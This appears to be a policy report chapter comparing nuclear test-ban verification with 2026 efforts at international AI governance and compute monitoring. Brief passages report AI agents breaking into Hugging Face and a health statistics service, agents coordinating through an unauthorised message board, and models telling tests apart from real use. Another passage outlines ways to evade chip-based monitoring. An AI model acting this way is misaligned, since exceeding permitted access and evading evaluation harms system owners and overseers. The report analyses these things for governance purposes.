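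The group ran three large trials. In 1984, stations sent brief measurements, such as the time and strength of each signal, mostly over the telecommunication lines of the world's weather services. In 1991, they also sent full recordings to experimental centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, near Washington. The third trial began full operation in January 1995 with a single centre in Arlington. A year later, 45 countries were supplying data from 127 stations, according to Ringdal's *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996).

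Ringdal, the group's scientific secretary, reported that one centre could collect and analyse this volume of data on time and send useful results to every participant. Where there were enough stations, the network detected and located events about as well as theory predicted. But coverage was uneven, and the group had not yet reached its goal of locating events to within 1,000 square kilometres on every continent. It also took much longer than expected to recruit countries, and many needed money or training.

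Negotiations on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) began in January 1994. The treaty's seismic network of 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations closely follows the design the group tested. Negotiators added stations that listen for underwater explosions, pick up very low-frequency sound in the air, or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The planned total is 321 stations and 16 laboratories, according to the CTBTO (2025), the organisation in Vienna that runs the network.

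The end of the Cold War made the treaty politically possible, and the United States hosted the main data centre for the last trial. Sweden contributed by having a tested design ready when the treaty became possible, as Ireland had a text ready for the NPT.

### A treaty that needs 44 ratifications

India used the consensus rule in the Conference on Disarmament to block the finished treaty. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to three.

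The vote could not remove a second veto, which the negotiators had written into the treaty. The treaty takes effect only after 44 named states ratify it. All of them had nuclear reactors and had taken part in the Geneva talks. Britain, China and Russia had insisted on a list that included India, Pakistan and Israel, because they did not want to give up testing while those three remained free to test. India objected that the treaty put pressure on it by name, and never signed.

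By July 2026, 188 states had signed the test ban treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to CTBTO (2026). The treaty still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to enter into force. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but have no ratification in force, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

Russia ratified the test ban treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, and presented this as matching the American position. The withdrawal took effect on 3 November, according to the United Nations' *Russian Federation* (2023). Russia remains a signatory and said it would keep taking part in the Vienna organisation's work.

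### Testing almost stopped anyway

Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests in the five decades before 1996, or about 40 a year. The CTBTO counts ten occasions since then on which countries have tested. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea has tested six times since 2006. The CTBTO's monitoring network detected all six North Korean tests.

It could do so because the signatories did not wait for the treaty to take effect. They set up a preparatory commission in 1996, paid for the stations and began sharing data. By February 2026, 307 of the 337 facilities were certified and operating. The organisation spends about $130 million a year, but The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that funding problems now threaten the monitoring.

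The treaty is only one reason for the decline in nuclear testing. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before negotiations began, and both had already learned a great deal from earlier tests. Better evidence of the treaty's influence is that France and China carried out their last acknowledged tests in 1996, as the talks were ending, and that India and Pakistan stopped after 1998 without ever signing. Unlike the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, the CTBT has also influenced the states that create the danger.

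That restraint is now in doubt. On 30 October 2025 President Trump said that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with others. On 6 February 2026 an American official accused China of secretly conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). China called the accusation groundless.

The dispute shows how much the network can detect without a treaty in force. It had recorded two very small events near China's old test site at Lop Nur that day, 12 seconds apart. Floyd (2026), who heads the Vienna organisation, said the network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and that these events were far too small to assess with confidence. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a signal that could fit either an explosion or an earthquake, and could not confirm or refute the American claim.

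A state can also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. In hard rock, the cavity reduces the explosion's apparent size by a factor of 20 to 40, according to a 2012 American study that Liang cites, so a 200-tonne explosion would look like one of five to ten tonnes. At a known test site, seismologists can sometimes detect explosions that small by comparing new signals with earlier ones.

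An inspection could help settle the matter. Under the treaty, an elected council of 51 members from every region (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt*, 2026) would decide whether to hold one. Thirty votes would be enough to approve it, so no great power could veto it. But nobody can request an inspection until the treaty takes effect.

Each side has claimed more than the record supports. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) cited the network's failure to find a test as a rebuttal, although the network could have missed a very small one. American officials treat their own unconfirmed accusation as a reason to act. *US will match Chinese low-yield N-tests* (AFP, 2026) reported in February that the United States was ready for low-yield tests. *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026) reported that an official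 again used the suspected Chinese tests to justify preparations in August.

The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) urges the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary checks at their former test sites in the meantime. Campaigners made the same proposal in 2005, and some governments dismissed it as premature.

Two lessons from the test ban apply to AI. Smaller states can build and run a monitoring system without waiting for every great power to ratify. However, a clause that requires named states to join before the treaty takes effect can block the strongest form of checking for decades.

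### The AI institutes and their network

The closest AI equivalents of Sweden's seismologists work in government testing institutes. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at the time of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Staff ask a model questions about dangerous biology, give it hacking tasks in a closed computer system, and try to get around the safeguards that should make it refuse. They also publish methods and software that others can use. Both institutes have since replaced the word "safety" in their names, with "security" in Britain and "standards and innovation" in the United States.

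In November 2024 ten governments launched an international network: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not among them. In joint exercises, several members' institutes have run the same tests on the same systems, in languages including Japanese and Swahili. One purpose was to learn how much results depend on choices such as how many attempts a model gets. The network has no power to inspect developers or set a pass mark. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

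Membership does not bring access to unreleased models. Developers grant this access separately, usually through voluntary agreements with one government. Anthropic and OpenAI signed such agreements with the American institute in August 2024. Washington can interrupt even Britain's access, as the White House's request of September 2026 showed. Most other institutes have to work mainly with models that are already public.

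The network's membership also differs from that of the Swedish group, which included both American and Soviet scientists. They worked on the same trials, which gave both governments reason to trust the results. An AI test designed only by American allies would be easier for Beijing to dismiss.

### Scientific reports

Two other bodies include experts from both countries, but they review evidence and do not test models. Governments at Bletchley Park commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisers. The report summarises research without recommending policies. The American government backed the first edition but not the second.

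The 2026 edition found that several developers had added safeguards during 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. It also found that models were increasingly able to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Seismologists never had this problem, because measuring an earthquake does not change it.

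The General Assembly created the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They must produce an annual report, policy-relevant but not prescriptive, for discussion at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Military AI is outside their mandate. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, although two of the members are American.

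Neither body can demand data from a company. They help a coalition by giving governments that distrust each other a shared account of the evidence to start from. Participants in VERTIC's workshops on nuclear disarmament took a similar view of expert groups, and wanted the mandate to come from the General Assembly so that all states would feel some ownership.

### What outsiders can check

A coalition could check a good deal without permission from Washington or Beijing, but much less of what happens before a model's release.

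| What to check | Possible without great-power consent? | How, and what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Released models | Yes | Testers can buy access, but the developer can change the model or close their account |
| Open weights | Yes | Testers can download and modify the model, but so can everyone else |
| Large data centres | Mostly | Satellite images, building permits and power use show size, but not what the chips are doing |
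| Incidents | Partly | Victims and reporting laws reveal some, but developers know of others first |
| Unreleased models | No, with limited exceptions | Needs the developer's cooperation, and its government can forbid it |
| Internal use | No | Needs company records or employees willing to talk |
| Training methods | No | Needs access to code, data and staff |

The British and American assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 shows that testers can examine a released model from a rival country. Open weights allow a more thorough check, because testers can remove the safeguards and see what the model can do without them. This matters for a rule on dangerous capabilities, since a criminal could also remove them. But once the weights are released, a coalition could only warn people and prepare defences.

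Epoch AI estimates the power of large data centres from satellite images of their cooling equipment, together with permits and company statements. A coalition could publish a register based on such estimates within a year or so, but the register could not confirm a company's claim to have paused training.

The EU's powers under the AI Act give it more reach than the table suggests. Employees can also provide information, and the EU's AI Office has run a channel for anonymous reports since November 2025. Neither the powers nor the channel would help much with a secret government project or a company that sold nothing in Europe.

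### Checking limits on compute

Most detailed proposals for verifying a limit on AI development focus on chips, because code is easy to copy and hide, while training a frontier model can take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised processors. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes one such proposal. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI development.

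States would first prohibit training above a set amount of compute. They would then move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory so that none went elsewhere. Inspectors or devices on the hardware would check that nobody used the chips for prohibited training. States would also restrict research that let developers train dangerous models with less compute. Barnett argues that slowing development or requiring certain safety methods would need much the same system as stopping development.

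In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check compliance. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on. The developer would keep a record of its training runs, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips to see whether the snapshots matched the record. The sample could be small. If a company secretly used 1,000 of its 100,000 declared chips for a prohibited run, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

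Inspectors cannot randomly sample chips they do not know about. Some chips have already been smuggled, and governments may refuse to open military data centres. Barnett considers new production much easier to track, because very few factories make advanced chips. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could begin counting chips and the machines that make them before the United States and China reach any agreement, though the United States would probably object.

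Developers might also spread a training run across many sites, each too small to require monitoring. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or looking for unusual data traffic between them, but a skilled developer might disguise the traffic. It is also hard to tell training apart from ordinary use without exposing a company's secrets. If states did not trust the monitoring, they could switch the chips off and let rivals confirm it, but they would lose all the useful work the chips were doing.

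Better training methods may be the hardest problem. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ operations today, and inspectors ignore any cluster too small to perform 10²⁴. An ignored cluster could train the same model after about four years at the slower rate, or little more than one year at the faster rate. Governments could lower the limit, but they would then have to monitor many more sites, including universities and ordinary businesses.

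Inspectors would also have trouble undoing a violation. A dangerous model might run on a few chips, and its weights would fit on a portable drive. Even a government that had deleted every copy could not easily prove it. Barnett concludes that preventing such a model from being trained is far more practical than containing it afterward.

Many of these questions are still open. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 research questions, including how to monitor known chips during a halt and which chips would need monitoring. Smaller states could pay for some of this work and run trials in their own data centres, where they need no one's permission. They could have one team try to hide a training run while another tried to find it, and invite American and Chinese scientists to watch.

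They would probably not have the 20 years that the seismologists had. Seismic monitoring improved during the treaty's delay because the instruments got better at detecting the same kinds of explosions. AI monitoring may instead become harder with delay. Barnett considers a state's refusal to accept inspectors reversible, since governments can change their minds, but advances in training methods almost impossible to reverse.

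## What smaller states have achieved on AI so far

Governments first held a summit on AI safety in November 2023. Since then, smaller states have hosted more summits, negotiated one treaty, helped to create a UN forum and, in September 2026, issued the joint call on frontier AI. Most of these efforts produced non-binding texts. The best evidence of a real effect comes from promises companies made in Seoul in 2024.

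### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park. Dawn reported that 28 states, including the United States and China, agreed on a declaration. The declaration acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, but it set no rules, which made it easy for the United States and China to sign.

The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, had two more practical results. Ten countries and the European Union endorsed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which led to the network of government testing institutes. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and one Chinese developer, Zhipu, also promised to publish safety policies before the next summit. Each company would state the level at which it considered risks intolerable, and promised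 not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

Anthropic and OpenAI already had such policies. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first in early February 2025, as the next summit was about to open in Paris. The summit deadline probably explains the timing. But each company wrote its own limits and can change them, and no outside body checks whether it keeps to them.

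France called its February 2025 meeting an "AI Action Summit" and gave more attention to investment and jobs. About 60 countries signed the final statement, including China and India, but the United States and Britain refused. In his speech, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation.

More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi a year later. It dealt mostly with spreading the benefits of AI, and its commitments were voluntary. The summits had regained the great powers' support, but the declaration committed them to even less on safety than companies had promised in Seoul.

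### A treaty with wide exemptions

The only binding treaty on AI in general is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. Its members adopted the treaty in May 2024, after talks that included the United States, Canada, Japan and several Latin American countries, but not China. Parties must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, assess its risks, and give people a way to complain when it harms them.

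The convention's exemptions cover much of what worries people about frontier AI. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it excludes national defence altogether. It also excludes research and development, unless testing could interfere with human rights. For private companies, each government may either apply the convention's duties directly or take "other appropriate measures", an option the United States had pressed for. A government could therefore ratify the convention without placing any new duty on a company that trains frontier models.

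Ten parties signed the convention on the first day, 5 September 2024, including the United States, Britain, Norway and the European Union. Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in early 2025. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and it did not have them by the end of 2025. The United States signed under the Biden administration, and two-thirds of the Senate seem unlikely to vote for the convention soon.

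### Military AI summits lose support

The Netherlands began a separate series of summits on military AI in The Hague in 2023, with South Korea as its partner. The series, known as REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), moved to Seoul in 2024 and to A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Unlike the talks on autonomous weapons, it covers every military use of AI, from logistics to targeting, and aims for voluntary good practice rather than a treaty.

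Horowitz and Kahn report in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that about 60 countries endorsed each of the first two outcome documents. China endorsed the first but not the second. Only 35 countries endorsed the third, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Both had sent much smaller delegations than in 2024. Ariga (2026) reports in *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* that 85 states attended, so most of them did not endorse the third document.

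The documents mainly call on armed forces to do things that few governments would openly reject, such as obeying the laws of war. Ariga suggests that governments hesitated because they do not want to accept limits that a rival ignores, and because some were unsure where they would stand with Washington or Beijing and did not want to endorse principles that might later cause trouble with either. Horowitz and Kahn similarly link the fall to worsening relations between the United States and Europe.

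If that explanation is right, a great power can weaken a voluntary agreement just by losing interest in it. Horowitz and Kahn still think the middle powers should continue regardless of who attends, because the summits can help armed forces learn to test and use AI safely. That would help the participants but do little to restrain the two countries with the most advanced military AI.

### The UN Global Dialogue

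In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, UN members agreed to start a regular discussion of AI governance, called the Global Dialogue. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on how it would work, and the General Assembly set it up in August 2025, in the same resolution that created the UN's scientific panel.

The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN ambassadors of two smaller states, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, chaired it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN members alongside companies, researchers and campaigners. The United States took part only at working level. Its speaker, a White House adviser, emphasised adoption and economic growth.

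The session produced a summary by its chairs and a proposal called the "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect the many existing AI initiatives so that their terms, risk categories and incident reports match. Costa Rica suggested reaching a minimum level of compatibility by 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports the plan partly because it is technical and could proceed even while the great powers disagree. If the initiatives were compatible, a developer in a poorer country could test a product once instead of separately for every market. Chatham House also accepts that the plan cannot bind the United States or China.

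This modest forum may not last, as the Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Tanner and colleagues summarise a later discussion in which some participants thought the Geneva talks were too abstract, while others saw them as the first real chance for governments in the global South to influence the direction of AI rules.

### The September 2026 call

The summer's accidents gave Norway and Finland an opportunity. As the General Assembly met in September, the UN's scientific panel published an account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), many agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Anthropic's models had also entered outside systems during tests, and the heads of several leading companies were calling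 for slower development.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had announced the cluster munitions talks in 2006 as foreign minister. In Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), he argued that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had admitted to losing control of their products. He was already telephoning other leaders. On 21 September, he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models".

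The text, as given in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

1. **To companies:** adopt open safety procedures, with compulsory testing before release and outside evaluators who get enough access to judge the risks.
2. **To governments and regional bodies:** agree on common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and see that every region has the expertise and trusted testing it needs.
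3. **To UN members:** explore a new international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when a model passes an agreed level of capability.

The first request is oddly addressed, because only a government can make testing compulsory and the signatories did not promise to do so in their own countries. Most of those outside the European Union had no law requiring it. The third request is the most ambitious, but it commits states only to "explore" the institution. A summary by the Norwegian news agency NTB made it sound stronger, describing a body that would summon states that had crossed the limits.

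Twenty-two leaders signed the call at launch, representing the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Other leaders can still sign. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day after the launch, so the call had gained at most one government. Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point would require about 64 countries.

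The same article lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as the most important absentees. South Korea and Brazil had not signed either, nor had any other country in Latin America or South Asia.

Fear of Washington does not fully explain who stayed away. Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU signed even though they had joined the American-led Pax Silica pact in June. Middle powers were competing to lead on AI as well as cooperating, and several absentees had projects of their own. France was about to chair a Security Council meeting on AI. Japan was planning a summit and promoting an existing code of conduct, the Hiroshima AI Process. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global agreement in 2027, when Britain leads the G20.

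### "No real power"

Two Norwegian professors dismissed the call within a week. Morten Goodwin, who works on AI at the University of Agder, told Eriksen (2026), in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*, that it had no real power and that a leader's signature does not determine what an American company develops. Goodwin favours regulation and thought such appeals might matter eventually, but saw this one as more evidence that Europe prefers regulating AI to building it. Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, called it a promise to want to make rules and pointed out that it came with no treaty, obligation or penalty.

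The sponsors had already partly conceded the point. On launch day, a radio host asked Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what a call would change. According to Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026), in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, Micaelsen admitted the question was fair but said Norway had little choice except to use every diplomatic tool it had, because a few companies in a few countries controlled the most advanced research. Støre also accepted that international control could not succeed without the United States and China.

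Langford is right that the September call is not binding. But the 2007 declaration that began the cluster munitions process was not binding either, and a treaty followed in 15 months. That declaration set a deadline and listed further meetings, and its signatories agreed to negotiate a ban. The September call does none of this, which is a more serious weakness than its lack of legal force.

### What followed in Paris

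Norway's government is preparing a strategy on AI safety, according to Urke's *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (2026). Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that the country will also make frontier AI its main priority when it leads digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027. On 12 November, Norway and Britain issued the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (UK government, 2026), which covers AI security and international governance as well as computing and defence.

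The most substantial follow-up came from France. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron gathered leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video, and nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), as published by the Dutch government, lists the September call among the efforts it builds on. The governments are Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Britain, France and Japan had not joined the September call. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

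The Paris text is more specific than the call. Developers promise to have ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, the stage outsiders find hardest to check. The signatories also agree to publish evaluation results in a standard format, leaving out sensitive findings, and governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers.

But many of the promises are qualified. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with what they already do. On incident reporting, the signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the text sets no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thought it was too weak.

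Google and Meta did not sign, although both had made the Seoul promises in 2024. No Chinese company signed. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign.

### The Security Council and the deal two days later

On 23 September, two days after the call, France used its turn as president of the Security Council to hold a meeting on frontier AI. The Council had discussed AI before, but the Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, describes this as the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of more capable systems, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged in the Council because AI makes it easier to misuse expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry.

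The company heads who spoke asked for more international rules than the American government would accept. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman called for common standards and fast incident reporting. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, together with ways for states to verify each other's commitments. Yoshua Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident.

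Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international discussion of AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China, by contrast, has long wanted the UN to be the main forum for AI rules, and is also setting up its own World AI Cooperation Organization. China gives up little by supporting global governance while the United States is certain to refuse it. Still, if China later rejects inspections, smaller states can cite its earlier support for global governance.

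On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions. The talks are called the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American version, because President Trump prefers that term for AI in general, and the "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one.

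The smaller states seem to have been bypassed when the United States and China agreed on Friday to exchange warnings. Norway and Finland had asked for something similar, shared incident reports, on Monday, and speakers at the Council had repeated the request on Wednesday. But Bessent had announced plans for an AI protocol with China in May, four months before Norway and Finland made their request. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that American officials had also announced the incident line before the two presidents sat down. The summer's accidents probably explain both the request and the incident line.

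As it stands, the channel between Washington and Beijing would do little for smaller states. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics service. OpenAI said this happened in June, during internal training and testing, and that it had no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records. The channel would not require either government to warn Australia about such a case.

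It is unclear what the United States and China would report to each other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported on 17 November that they had not said who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert. They also had not announced a separate date for the November talks. Bessent expected the agenda to include checks on advanced systems before release, but the Chinese summary did not mention such checks.

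The November dialogue appears to have produced no published result by early December, apart from that month's agreement between Trump and Xi on military decisions. Smaller states could draft a shared definition of an incident, as Ireland once drafted text for non-proliferation. Neither great power seems to have a definition ready.

### Safety or access first?

The call's sponsors would also have to win over governments that see AI mainly as something they lack. In September, 128 of the 194 speakers in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Many were not asking for protection from frontier models. The UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva dialogue, and governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

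*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects speeches from outside the West and China. Nigeria's was the sharpest: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Pakistan took the calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". India insisted on each country's right to build its own models. Bangladesh wanted technology transfer and affordable access, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo supported a fund to build capacity.

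These governments have reason to worry that a non-proliferation rule could lock in the American and Chinese lead. Compulsory testing could have a similar effect if only rich countries had approved laboratories. India never joined the NPT and is unlikely to welcome a similar treaty for software.

But their objections differ. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposes early regulation on principle and promised companies limited liability. Barbados, by contrast, asked for rules that every state has had a chance to shape. South Africa, which signed the call, also wants Africa to have a say, and linked this to the minerals the continent supplies. Turkey's foreign minister signed too, and a day later President Erdoğan went further and asked for a UN convention. Many of these governments seem willing to accept safety rules if they help write them and get something in return.

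The call says that stronger oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI, and it promises every region scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. Kenya and South Africa may have signed partly because of these commitments. But the call offers no money, computing power or staff.

The great powers have more to offer, and their groups are larger. Tanner and colleagues report that 34 countries joined the United States in a June statement on AI opportunity and growth, and that 29 signed the agreement in July to found China's AI organisation. Countries such as Nigeria and Bangladesh can expect chips, models or training from at least one of these groups, while the September call has so far offered them only an invitation to further discussion.

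### Scoring the record

The table applies the four tests to each initiative. For the channel between the United States and China, the question about cause is whether smaller states brought it about.

| Initiative | Do members obey? | Do outsiders change? | Did it cause the change? | Does it reach those who create the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Partly: many companies published safety policies | Little sign | Probably, for some companies in 2025 | Partly: most leading American developers, one Chinese |
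| Council of Europe convention | Too early: not in force at the end of 2025 | Little sign | No evidence | Barely: the United States signed but has not ratified, and the exemptions are wide |
| Military AI summits | Hard to tell: the promises are general | No: support is falling | No evidence | No: neither great power endorsed the 2026 text |
| UN Global Dialogue | No rule to obey | Not applicable | Not applicable | Only as a place to talk |
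| September 2026 call | Nothing specific to obey | A little: three absentees signed the Paris text | Possibly | No |
| Paris declaration | Too early | Too early | Too early | Partly: OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Google, Meta or any Chinese company |
| Security Council meeting | No rule to obey | No sign | Not applicable | Both great powers took part but accepted nothing |
| US–China incident channel | Too early: terms undefined | Not applicable | Probably not | Yes, if it works |

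None of these efforts passes all four tests. The Seoul promises do best, partly because of their design. The hosts asked companies directly, named a specific document and set a date, so anyone could see in February 2025 which companies had delivered. The Paris declaration does only the first of these. It asks developers for shutdown mechanisms without saying when they must be ready or who will check them.

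A defender of the call could reply that ten weeks is too short to judge it. Aiken's first proposal on nuclear weapons looked no more impressive in 1958, and the Irish resolution took three more years to pass. Three events in 2027 will show whether the call produces results: the second Global Dialogue in May, a Swiss AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June, and Britain's G20 presidency, for which Burnham has promised to seek a single set of global standards. Norway and Finland could use any of them to replace the call's word "explore" with a date for negotiations.

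## Competing plans for a coalition on advanced AI

The September 2026 call asked UN members to explore a new institution for frontier AI, but did not say what to do if the United States refused to take part. Several groups have written more detailed plans. One would punish any state that tried to build superintelligence, and another would put the United States and China in charge of a ban. A third would have middle powers build a frontier model together. The policy analyst Anton Leicht thinks middle powers should stop trying to control AI development and instead prepare for its effects. A government could not easily follow all of this advice at once. For example, a joint model would need American chips, which Washington would be very unlikely to sell to countries that were threatening it with sanctions.

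### Deterring every state, including the superpowers

Conjecture, a London AI company, and the campaign group ControlAI have drafted an agreement that middle powers could start without either superpower. Their reasoning starts from a companion study, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which assumes that access to AI will overwhelmingly determine which states prevail. It forecasts that once AI does most AI research, the country with the best models will also improve them fastest, so its lead can only grow. Other countries could then do little except ally with a superpower and hope that it respected their sovereignty after it won, which the drafters call the "Vassal's Wager". Such an alliance would also not protect anyone from a superintelligence that its developer could not control.

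Members would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of non-members' AI services. If a state pursued dangerous AI research without accepting inspection, members would respond in steps:

1. tighter export controls
2. sanctions on particular targets
3. broad trade embargoes
4. complete economic isolation

In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would set the red lines, and the penalty for crossing each, in advance. All members would then act at once, making it harder for the target to single one out for retaliation.

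The agreement would take effect once its members represented at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. The drafters wanted a group large enough to pressure a superpower but possible to assemble without one. The population condition is harder to meet. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea easily exceed 20% of world GDP but have only about 9% of the world's people. They would need India, or several other large developing countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. India, Pakistan and Nigeria all warned at the UN in September against safety rules that might hold back their development. The 20 countries that signed the September call have roughly 15% of world GDP and 6% of the population.

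The plan's drafters expect that the coalition, if it did form, would grow because staying outside would become a greater disadvantage. Eventually each superpower might see an advantage in joining first, since it could then help to isolate the other.

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, praises the draft for its honesty about what it would take to change American behaviour from outside, but considers the plan impossible because of those same requirements. The plan offers its members no way to back down, and any of them could gain a great deal by defecting. Washington might offer one member a tariff exemption and another more troops. The first version of the agreement did not deal with this problem. Its drafters have since suggested heavy penalties for defectors, but those would make governments more reluctant to sign.

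The drafters concede that their plan could fail if American or Chinese leaders believed that superintelligence was close and would settle every later contest in their favour. Those leaders might then accept even complete isolation, which would leave the coalition with only sabotage or military force. The UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments would not accept that a training run qualifies. Both superpowers also have nuclear weapons, and many of the coalition's most likely members rely on American ones for protection.

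### A ban led by Washington and Beijing

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian group where Barnett works, argue instead that a halt has to include the United States and China (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country might catch up within a couple of years.

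The two would be the first members of an executive council, which could later admit states with particular influence over AI. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. That is a hundredth of the Californian threshold and less than the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. The treaty would rely on much the same monitored data centres as Barnett's proposal, but would exempt groups of chips up to the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025. People could keep using existing AI models. The halt might last for decades.

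Every other country would eventually have to join, but MIRI argues that the treaty could work before then. Members would refuse to sell advanced chips or chipmaking machines to outsiders. They would also monitor their own data centres so that outsiders could not rent computing power there. The chips that outsiders already had would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Members would ban AI services from non-member countries and make it a crime for their citizens to assist prohibited research anywhere.

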